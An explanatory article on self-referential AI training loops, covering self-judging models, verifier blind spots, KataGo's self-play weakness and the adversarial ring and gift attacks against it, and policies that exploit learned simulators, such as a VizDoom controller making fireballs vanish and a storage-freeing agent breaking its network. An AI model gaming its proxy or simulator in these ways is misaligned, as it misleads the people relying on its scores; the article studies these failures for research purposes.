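# Self-Referential Learning Loops: When an AI System Makes Its Own Training World and Judges Its Own Hypotheses

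## What a self-referential learning loop is, and the argument against trusting one

A self-referential learning loop uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system's own outputs as part of the material for its next round of training. Examples include a Go program that improves by playing copies of itself, a language model that writes its own practice problems, and a robot controller that rehearses inside a simulator the system has learned. Developers use these loops partly because people can write only so much text and grade only so many answers. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, warned that high-quality data for training large models might soon run short. A system that produces its own material avoids that limit, but its errors may also go uncorrected, and its outputs may become steadily more consistent with one another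 without becoming more accurate.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to raise a score. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a judge of some kind gives the action a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. An action can be a move by a Go program or a piece of text from a language model. The part of the system that chooses actions is called its policy. The algorithm uses only the reward, so a mistaken reward changes the parameters just as much as a correct one.

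### Four questions about a loop

Describing a learning loop means saying who makes the tasks or the world in which the system practises, who acts there, who judges the result, and what the training updates. For example, a language model practising arithmetic might write the sums and answer them, while a calculator marks the answers and training updates the model's parameters. The calculator is an outside check because its verdict does not depend on the model's current beliefs. If the model instead marks its own answers by whether they look right, only the judge has changed, and the marks may rise much as before, but they now measure the model's agreement with its own answers rather than whether those answers are correct.

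"Outside" here means outside the system's beliefs, not necessarily outside the machine. A loop is closed when no information about its subject matter enters after the start, so a closed loop can still contain an outside check. The arithmetic loop is closed even with the calculator in it, because the rules of arithmetic were there from the beginning.

It also matters what the loop updates. If the same parameters are used to produce answers and to judge them, each update changes the standard of judgment as well as the answers. Other loops leave the parameters unchanged and update a library of written skills or notes.

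### The argument in steps

The case against trusting a loop that has no outside check runs as follows.

1. Training selects whatever the judge rewards. Truth influences the result only as far as it influences the reward.
2. A judge built from the system's beliefs rewards agreement with those beliefs.
3. An error that the generator and the judge share therefore costs nothing, and training has no reason to remove it.
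4. So the skill that the system measures in itself can rise while the truth of its outputs does not.

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Survival is the Only Reward* that a system that generates its own training data has no built-in way to tell good data from bad, and that internal coherence is an unreliable stand-in for validity. They also deny that adding a second model as a checker would help, because the two models tend to start cooperating tacitly. They base this claim on their own earlier work, and it is stronger than the four steps require.

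Training follows the reward by construction, but the argument's weak point is its assumption that the judge shares the generator's errors. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a system that usually fails to factorise 8,051 may have no trouble multiplying 83 by 97 to test a proposed answer. Its mistakes as a judge then differ from its mistakes as a generator, and it can learn a good deal from marking its own work. How much the two sets of mistakes overlap has to be tested empirically for each loop.

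The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. *The Blind Curator* (2026) examines agents that keep a library of skills and discard the ones that fail. The agents could tolerate errors that fell equally in both directions, but once the judge was biased enough towards passing failures, they stopped discarding bad skills. The damage showed up in their final results only in some settings. An overly strict judge was safer, though it could leave an agent with too few skills.

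### A coin that confirms the wrong belief

For example, suppose a system believes that a fair coin lands heads 70% of the time, meaning only that it stores this probability and uses it. The system never tosses the real coin. It simulates tosses from its own belief, so 70% of them come up heads. It then scores each candidate belief by log loss, which for each toss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the belief gave to the simulated outcome. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

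| Belief | Average log loss on simulated tosses | Average log loss on real tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 70% of the time (false) | 0.611 | 0.780 |
| Heads 50% of the time (true) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The false belief has a loss of 0.357 on each head and 1.204 on each tail, so its average loss on simulated tosses is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611. The true belief has a loss of 0.693 on every toss. Training on simulated tosses to minimize loss therefore selects the false belief, even though the true belief has the lower average loss on real tosses.

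If simulated heads come up with probability q, a belief p has an average loss of −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)], which is smallest when p equals q. A system that simulates tosses from its own belief will therefore find that belief to be the best one available, whether it is 70% or any other figure. Simulating a million more tosses would only favour the false belief more heavily, whereas a hundred real tosses that split evenly would favour the true one by odds of about 6,000 to 1. A proof in information theory generalises this point to what any computation can add without new data.

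The measured score can also improve while accuracy gets worse. Suppose training can adjust the simulator too, and it lowers the loss by raising the belief in heads to 90%. The loss on simulated tosses drops from 0.611 to 0.325, because a coin that nearly always lands heads is easy to predict. The loss on real tosses rises from 0.780 to 1.204.

The coin is an extreme case because the system has a single belief and knows nothing else that bears on it. A system with many beliefs may discover that two of them conflict and give one up, which is a real correction without new data. But a belief that conflicts with nothing, like the one about the 70% coin, survives this scrutiny.

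### Several copies of the same newspaper

The underlying idea is older than machine learning. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines someone who checks his memory of a train's departure time by picturing a page of the timetable. He argues in section 265 that the remembered page cannot confirm the remembered time if nothing can test the page itself. He compares this to buying more copies of the same morning paper to check a story, and writes that "justification consists in appealing to something independent." In section 267, he describes an engineer who justifies the dimensions of an imagined bridge by running loading tests on its material, also in imagination. This closely resembles an AI system testing its designs in a simulator made from its own assumptions.

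Wittgenstein, however, wrote the passage as part of his attack on the idea of a private language, one whose words only its speaker could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* entry explains that readers often mistake section 265 for an argument about the reliability of memory, when the issue is whether the private speaker ever established a meaning to remember. The newspaper is only an analogy here, but a good one, because it distinguishes the number of checks from their independence.

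*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents that work through a computer's command line. On average, the agents checked their complete solutions 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, the report was usually right, though the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. The checks also passed many wrong solutions, even though these agents can run programs and look at the results, which makes them much better placed than the believer in the biased coin.

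### Measuring what a judge fails to see

Measuring what a judge misses requires an answer key that is kept out of the loop. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports such a test on school mathematics problems. A small "student" model answered each problem, and a second model judged the answer without seeing the key. Accepted answers went to the user. A teacher model replaced the rejected ones, and its corrections became the student's next training data. In the main run, with a student of 7 billion parameters, the judge's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% in every round, while the true error rate of the delivered answers, measured with the key, varied between 14% and 32%.

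This directly confirms only part of the argument, that a score computed through the judge may not reflect a decline the judge cannot detect. The student got worse because training on another model's corrections damaged it, as happened with every teacher the researchers tried, and not because the loop had rewarded shared errors. The estimated score also stayed flat, whereas under the argument it could have risen. The result comes from a single training run by researchers at a small company, using models well behind the best of 2026, though a gap of 3% against 14% or more is hard to attribute to chance.

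Rajput and colleagues also measured the judge's blind spot, the share of wrong answers it accepts. With the same judge, the blind spot grew from 12% for the smallest student to 55% for one with 14 billion parameters, then levelled off. They attribute this to more capable students making subtler mistakes. If they are right, a judge that is adequate at the start of a successful loop may be inadequate later. On harder problems, a stronger judge cut the blind spot for the 7-billion-parameter student from 42% to about 5%, but partly by rejecting correct answers. It rejected 46% of the answers, although only 39% were wrong.

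From this they derive a rough floor. If a loop learns only from the errors its judge detects, the share of wrong answers reaching the user should settle above zero, at or below the initial error rate multiplied by the initial blind spot. On the harder problems, that would be about 0.39 × 0.42, or 16%, with the weaker judge and about 2% with the stronger. A synthetic simulation supports the floor, but it remains theoretical for real models because none of the loops they ran improved the student.

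### Schaul's closed system

Schaul (2024), who is optimistic about closed loops, gives the most careful statement of when one should work. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* defines a closed system as one with no inputs or outputs. The system contains an agent that changes over time, and an observer outside it assesses the agent's performance. Schaul calls this an improvement process only if performance keeps increasing by the observer's measure, and self-improvement if the agent's outputs also influence its later learning.

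Because the system is closed, the agent cannot receive the observer's assessment and has to learn from proxies inside the system, such as a reward function or a learned critic. In the coin example, the proxy is the loss on simulated tosses, while the observer cares about the loss on real tosses. By Schaul's definition, the drift from 70% to 90% was not an improvement, however low the loss on simulated tosses was.

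He sets three conditions.

- **Feedback.** The proxy must carry enough information to learn from, and it must agree with the observer's measure and go on agreeing as the agent changes.
- **Coverage.** The agent's self-made data must keep spanning every situation the observer cares about. Good feedback does not secure this, since a judge that always ranks the better behaviour higher is no help if the agent never tries that behaviour.
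- **Scale.** The system needs enough computing power and memory. Schaul regards this as a practical and probably temporary constraint, and sets it aside.

The argument depends mostly on the feedback condition. In reinforcement learning, an agent that overrates an action can correct itself by trying the action, receiving a low reward and choosing it less often. Schaul points out that the reward is not corrected in this way: "What can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself." If the low reward was a mistake, the agent learns to avoid a good action, and nothing later in the process reverses this. The designer of a closed system must therefore get the feedback right at the outset.

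Schaul still holds that a closed system can improve "vastly beyond what is present in its initial data or knowledge" when the conditions are met. His example is an agent that has only a collection of unproved mathematical statements and a program that verifies proofs. The agent earns a reward for each new proof that passes, accumulates lemmas, and might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, without receiving any new data. The axioms determine which proofs are valid, but finding those proofs can take an enormous amount of work, which the closed system does.

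The proof verifier is an outside check because its verdict does not depend on what the agent believes, so the Riemann example is compatible with the argument against self-judging loops. Schaul says that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem. For language in general, he judges that no current method of training language models provides good enough feedback for a closed system. Human preferences are the right standard, but collecting them opens the system. A model trained to imitate those preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

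Schaul proposes replacing one universal judge with many "language games", each a narrow exchange with its own scoring rule. No single game needs to match the observer's purpose exactly, as long as something selects games that do more good than harm. But the selector also needs feedback, so the problem remains, and Schaul leaves open whether measures such as learning progress would keep its choices in line with the observer's purpose. His position paper offers arguments but no experiments. He and a sceptic disagree mainly about how many subjects besides mathematics can supply a judge that stays accurate as the agent changes.

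Dodgson and colleagues tried to build such a judge from physical consequences. They ask that the signal that decides which self-made data to keep be external to the model's internal representations, follow causally from the model's actions, and be hard for the model to manipulate. Their agents wrote code to free up storage space in a network of simulated computers, and only code that gained space went into the next training set. In separate test runs of one lineage, the average space gained per run rose from about 5,200 megabytes for the untrained version to 18,100 after one round of training and 25,600 by the thirteenth version, with a long plateau near 20,000 in between. The gains are real, because an agent could not free disk space just by making a persuasive argument. But the paper's claim that this design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy is too strong. Free space is a proxy for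 anything else a person might want, and some runs ended only when the agent had left the simulated network too broken to use.

### Which part is self-made

Loops differ in which parts the system makes for itself, and the argument is much stronger against some of those parts than others. It is strongest when the system judges its own answers. For example, a language model that treats its most common answer as correct cannot reject that answer when it is wrong.

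The problem is easier to overlook when a system makes its own training world, because the rule for judging success can be faultless. Suppose a robot's policy practises in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens next given the present state and an action, and earns reward for distance covered. Distance is a good measure, but if the simulator predicts that an odd way of moving carries the robot ten metres, when a real robot would fall over, the policy still earns the reward for ten metres, because the reward is calculated from the simulator's predictions.

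A model can write its own tasks and still be graded correctly. If it writes programming puzzles and a computer runs the code to find the right output, the grades are correct regardless of what the model believes. The risk is that the puzzles cover too little. The model may keep writing puzzles of a kind it can already solve, or puzzles unlike anything people need solved, and correct grading doesn't prevent either problem.

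When a system makes only its own opponents, even more stays outside its control. In AlphaZero-style training, where a program learns a board game entirely by playing against itself, the rules decide who won, and the program's beliefs can't change the result. People wrote those rules, which also keep the search for new strategies manageable, as Hughes and colleagues observe. But copies of one player tend to have the same weaknesses. If none of the copies can exploit a flaw, it never causes a loss, so the program never loses reward for it, even though every game is scored correctly.

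## Self-play in Go: the system makes its opponents but not the rules

KataGo, a program that learned Go through self-play, is stronger than the best human professionals but still had a serious weakness that all its copies shared. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when the players pass one after the other, and whoever holds more of the board wins. David Wu published KataGo as open-source software in 2019. Its training extends the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero.

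### The training loop

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and has two main outputs. Its policy head gives a probability to each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the training as a repeated cycle of four steps.

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It tries moves that the policy head rates as likely, uses the value head to evaluate the positions they lead to, and spends more effort on the lines that look best. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.
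2. The program plays a move that the search favours, and does this for both colours until the game is over.
3. The rules of Go determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the policy head to predict the search's choices, and the value head to predict who won.

Suppose the policy head gives a strong move a probability of only 5%. If the search finds that the move captures a large group, it favours that move, and training raises its probability. The next search then starts from better suggestions. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu calls this a feedback loop. The network learns from a stronger player, which is the network itself combined with search.

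The search relies on the network's own value head, so the outside check comes only in the third step. If the value head gives Black a 95% chance of winning and Black loses, the log loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and training lowers the estimate for similar positions.

KataGo learned enough from this loop to beat ELF OpenGo after a small part of its eventual training. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

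### Who decides which positions occur

The program gets feedback from the rules only on the games it plays. Both players use the same network, so the network largely determines which positions arise, much as a language model that writes its own practice questions determines what it practises.

An exact judge can even confirm a false belief. The value head learns from the results of games between two copies of KataGo, and the winner is not always the side that would have won with best play. Suppose the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe. One copy doesn't try to capture the group and the other doesn't defend it, so it is still there at the end. The rules correctly count it for its owner, and training moves the value head towards that result. A few games in which the group happened to be captured would push the value head the other way, but only if such positions came up often enough.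 Schaul's coverage condition describes this problem.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Self-play removes many weaknesses, because the system loses games when a copy of itself exploits a flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore expected KataGo's training to have eliminated the weaknesses that are easy to find. But learning to beat its own past versions is not enough to rid a system of every weakness, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

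Suppose version 1 always plays rock. Version 2, trained to beat it, always plays paper, version 3 always plays scissors, and version 4 always plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, which would look like steady progress, but version 4 is identical to version 1, and anyone who knows it always plays rock can beat it every time.

Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, the average amount the best possible opponent gains beyond what it would get if both sides played perfectly. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, a player that always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. One that chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% has an exploitability of 0.3, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the games and loses 20%. Only a player that chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. But that player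 breaks even against everyone, so training that rewards beating the latest version gives it no advantage.

Some idealised forms of self-play solve the problem. If each new version learns the best reply to all past play, the average of that play converges on an unexploitable strategy. The proof requires an exact best reply at every stage, which nobody can compute for a game with roughly 10^172 possible positions. Wang and colleagues also cite an argument that games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as players get stronger, which would make the gap between theory and practice harmless for a program as good as KataGo.

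KataGo's developers watch for this problem. In April 2026, KataGo's training site listed nearly 93 million training games and about 2 million separate games for rating the networks. The developers pair a variety of networks in the rating games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but they caution that the ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only one another. This variety can expose a weakness only if at least one of the networks can exploit it.

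### An opponent from outside the loop

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random parameters and learned from its own moves, not KataGo's. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on any position but didn't need to see its parameters. The untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so they started it against early versions of KataGo and raised the opponent's strength as it began to win.

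Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against the strongest network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. That defeated the first adversary completely, so they trained a second one against the patched program.

The second adversary used just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network without search. It won 973 games in 1,000 against the original network at 4,096 visits per move, a level the researchers estimate is well above the best human players. At ten million visits it still won 72% of its games, but it played only 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties. That much search takes more than an hour per move on good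 consumer hardware.

The adversary is still bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and earned a novice's rank. It was at some disadvantage there because its search assumed that humans would reply as KataGo does, but the researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the rock-paper-scissors pattern persists at superhuman strength.

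### How the blunder works

The adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones form a closed ring, with the adversary's stones both inside and outside it. If the adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring, it captures the whole ring, and the loss is usually large enough to decide the game.

A Go expert on the team annotated a typical example. The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. Around move 20, the adversary began a small group of stones in one quarter of the board. The group looked dead by normal standards, but from move 74 the adversary used it to help build an encirclement, which took more than 100 moves to close. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin,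 but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. The expert thought that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found the move.

In games like this, KataGo's value head typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. This estimate is badly wrong, but it often doesn't collapse until one move before the capture.

More search helps, but not reliably, because the search still uses the network's mistaken evaluations until it reads far enough ahead to reach the capture. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight at 500,000 visits. But adversaries trained against deeper search learned to set the trap earlier. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion.

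People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have since used the same kind of attack against several other leading programs.

Wu's explanation is that rings break rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because an opponent cannot fill both at once. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the four points diagonal to it, but this test can be wrong for a ring. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups. Wu adds that the shape also confuses people at first, but they usually grasp it quickly once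 someone explains it.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games, about one in 1,250, from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. KataGo's loop was no longer closed, because people outside it were now supplying information about which positions mattered. The repair worked against the existing adversary, which lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

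Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, extended this work to later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's network design. The table gives the win rates of newly trained adversaries. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary published by FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the researchers worked.

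| Network under attack | Defence | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some games start from ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More than twice as much of this training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same network, more search | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further positions taken from the new attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
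| Arms-race version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New network design | Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The rates don't form a trend, since each depends partly on how long the researchers trained the adversary. Every defence failed against at least one attack designed for it, though the defences usually made attacks require more compute. For instance, another new adversary beat the arms-race version in 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

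The hardened KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen in the arms race without learning the general idea. It lost to rings with a different size, position or interior, although these differences are minor to a human player and the defence is about equally easy in each case. With a little search, it beat nearly all of the adversaries from earlier rounds almost every time, so it was not stuck in a rock-paper-scissors cycle where each new version loses the ability to beat an older one.

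Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that does not involve rings. In their "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, although it worked less well against deeper search. KataGo had trained under the repetition rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids, but the network still failed to recognise a rare position in which the rule mattered.

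### Is the weakness still there?

Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover.

More recent evidence is informal. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, received a two-stone handicap and beat KataGo two games to one. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who said that the ring trick had played no part in Shin's wins and would no longer work against KataGo. Morse also believed that many other patterns of error exist, most of them harder for people to understand. Morse's opinion is informed, but earlier repairs also stopped the known trick and then failed once researchers trained a new adversary.

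KataGo has changed since the 2024 attacks. Its site added a strong new network in March 2026, and that summer the project released networks based on transformers, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no results for rings. Switching to transformers does not by itself fix the weakness, since the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 78% of its games to an adversary tuned against it.

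### Coverage or generalisation?

Tseng and colleagues built that program to test one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's earlier networks were convolutional, so they processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for safe groups that fails on large rings. Since a transformer trained on its own self-play games had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play remained a likely one. They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not train a comparable program without self-play. They acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

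Network design still seems to affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested networks that mix convolutional and transformer layers, playing the adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust than a similar convolutional one but still vulnerable.

Most plausibly, KataGo misjudged rings because its network generalised badly from ordinary groups, and self-play did not correct the error because the copies seldom produced positions that would have exposed it. Adding such positions to the training data removed many of the errors, which supports the explanation about self-play. The bad generalisation explains why each repair covered so little beyond the added examples.

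The argument against self-judging loops doesn't apply directly to KataGo, because it never judged its own games and its skill holds up against professionals and rival programs that had no part in its training. But its error in evaluating rings lasted through years of correctly scored games, until an opponent from outside the loop exposed it.

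## Learning inside a learned simulator: how a model's errors become rewards

A Go program can practise under the real rules because programmers can write them down exactly. Nobody can write exact rules for how a crowded street behaves or how a robot's feet meet uneven ground, so developers sometimes let a policy practise in a world model, a simulator learned from data.

### From recordings to imagined practice

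Training usually has two stages. In the first, developers record transitions from the real environment, each containing a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The world model receives the state and the action and predicts the next state and the reward. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predictions closer to the recorded outcomes, which serve as an outside check on this stage.

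In the second stage, the policy practises only in the model. From a starting state, the policy chooses an action and the model predicts the next state and reward. The policy then chooses another action from the predicted state, and the process repeats. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout, and its length the horizon. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy using the predicted rewards. Practising this way costs little and avoids damaging robots, and thousands of rollouts can run at once.

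A learned simulator uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors build up. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this on simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh made compressed copies of the simulators by setting 30% of their parameters to zero, then compared the originals and the copies with a crude forecast that nothing would change. One step ahead, the copies kept 90% of the originals' advantage over that forecast. After 100 steps, or two seconds of motion, they kept 39%, and by 368 steps they did worse than the crude forecast, a decline that a single-step test would not have detected.

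### How training finds the errors

A world model tends to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the recordings. Training moves the policy away from actions that look worse than they are because of the model's errors, and towards actions that look better than they are.

This happens even if the errors are random and as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 actions, all of which earn zero reward in reality. Ninety of them appear often in the recordings, so the model's estimates for those have a typical error of 0.1. The other ten rarely appear, so their typical error is 1. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the highest estimate will average about 0.25 among the familiar actions and about 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones. A policy that picks the highest estimate will choose an unfamiliar action about 99% of the time, and the model will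 usually have predicted a reward that doesn't exist.

Real trials would correct the estimate, but repeating the action inside the model only produces the same imaginary reward. The recordings can't correct it either, because they contain almost no examples of the action. The error persists for the same reason as the belief in the 70% coin, although a world model at least starts from real data and may be accurate where those data are plentiful.

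As the policy's score in the model improves, the situations the model has to predict also change. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a model on data from one policy, then kept changing the policy without retraining the model. The model's error grew as the policy became less like the one that had collected the data, but it grew more slowly when the model had been trained on more data. More data therefore also helps somewhat in situations the data doesn't contain.

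### The fireballs that never formed

The best-known example of a policy exploiting its simulator comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The task is set in VizDoom, a version of the video game Doom for AI research, where the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

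Their agent had three components.

- **Vision (V)** compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers.
- **Memory (M)** is a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. It predicts the next frame's 64 numbers as a range of possibilities with probabilities, and also predicts whether the agent dies.
- **The controller (C)** is a very small policy, with 1,088 parameters. It chooses an action from the 64 numbers and M's internal memory.

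An agent acting at random first played 10,000 games. V and M learned from recordings of these games, and M then replaced the game. An evolutionary algorithm tested many versions of the controller on M's predictions and favoured those that survived longest. M therefore both generated the fireballs and determined whether they had killed the agent.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts. It could also move in ways that made fireballs disappear as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller could read the model's internal memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the inner workings of the game engine. The controller could therefore learn to manipulate the simulation instead of dodging fireballs.

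To fix this, they made the simulator noisier. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of M's next frame is. At a low temperature, M nearly always produces the most likely frame, and raising the temperature makes unlikely frames more common. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game. The ± figures show the spread between games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
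|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Nearly any policy would have scored close to the maximum, so the controller had no reason to learn to dodge, and in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which averaged 210. This failure differs slightly from the vanishing fireballs because the error was present everywhere, so the policy did not have to find it. At 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller trained in it beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820.

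The added noise contains no information about Doom, yet it improved the policy's performance in the real game. This is probably because a trick that depends on one exact chain of predictions stops working when the chain varies, while dodging still works. The simulated scores fell steadily as the temperature rose, so a developer who used them to decide how much noise to add would have chosen 0.10, which gave the worst controller of the five. Identifying 1.15 as the best setting required scores from the real game.

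### A robot that almost never fell in imagination

Singh found a similar gap with a more recent method, using a trained simulator for ANYmal D that had been released with recordings of ten 20-second walks. Singh trained three new simulators on the recordings, then trained a policy in each. These policies earned imagined returns of 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the released simulator. Singh tested all four in a conventional physics program. The three policies with the higher imagined returns fell in every episode, and the fourth fell in 10%.

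The robot never falls in the recordings, so the new simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. At most 0.2% of their imagined episodes ended in a fall. By Singh's measure, the failed policies' imagined states and commands were also about seven times as far from the training data as those of the original developers' policy.

Singh, an independent researcher, worked with a 2017 laptop, a hand-built physics model and no actual robot, so the tests show only that the policies failed outside the simulators they were trained in. Training in the released simulator did not guarantee good walking either, since two later policies trained in it fell in 37% of episodes. Still, the imagined returns ranked the policies incorrectly, and a developer without the physics tests would have chosen one that always fell.

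### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this kind of mistake into a definition. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. Let T be the real transition model and T′ the learned one. The value of a policy π under T, written J_T(π), is the total reward that π would earn on average if the world followed T, with later rewards counting for less. The two models are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

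J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

π gets more reward than π′ in reality but less in the simulator. In VizDoom, π could be a controller that dodges fireballs, and π′ could be one that makes them disappear in the simulator.

The definition concerns how a simulator ranks policies. A simulator that overstated every policy's score by 50 points would be inaccurate but would still rank the policies correctly. More accurate predictions also don't guarantee better policies. Singh further trained 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the physics program. All 18 then predicted the program's behaviour more accurately, both one and eight steps ahead, but for 13 of them, most of the policies trained inside them failed to walk properly.

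The paper's main theorem shows that a reversed pair exists under three conditions.

1. The set of available policies is rich enough. It must contain at least one policy together with every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities.
2. Neither model gives every policy the same value.
3. The two models do not already rank all the policies identically.

The proof uses small adjustments to a policy. If some adjustment raises the policy's value in reality but lowers it in the simulator, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give a reversed pair. Such an adjustment can be absent throughout the region only if, for every policy there, the same direction improves value fastest in both reality and the simulator. The paper proves that if this holds over even a small region, the two must rank all policies identically, which the third condition rules out.

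The problem remains even if only good policies are allowed, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best one. The theorem also holds for policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. But it proves only that a reversed pair exists; training may never find the pair, and the difference between the two policies may be too small to matter. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions.

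### How far ahead a model is safe

The paper's second theorem gives a condition that rules out large reversals. It assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and defines a safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

- **ε** (epsilon) is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. A reversal exceeds ε only if π is better than π′ by more than ε in reality and worse by more than ε in the simulator.
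- **δ** (delta) is the model's error. For a given state and action, it is the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities that the next state will belong to any particular group of states. The formula uses the worst case over all states and actions, so δ runs from 0 for a perfect model to 1.
- **H** is the longest effective horizon at which the theorem guarantees that no reversal exceeds ε. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. If γ is 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps.

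If ε is 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 then gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long.

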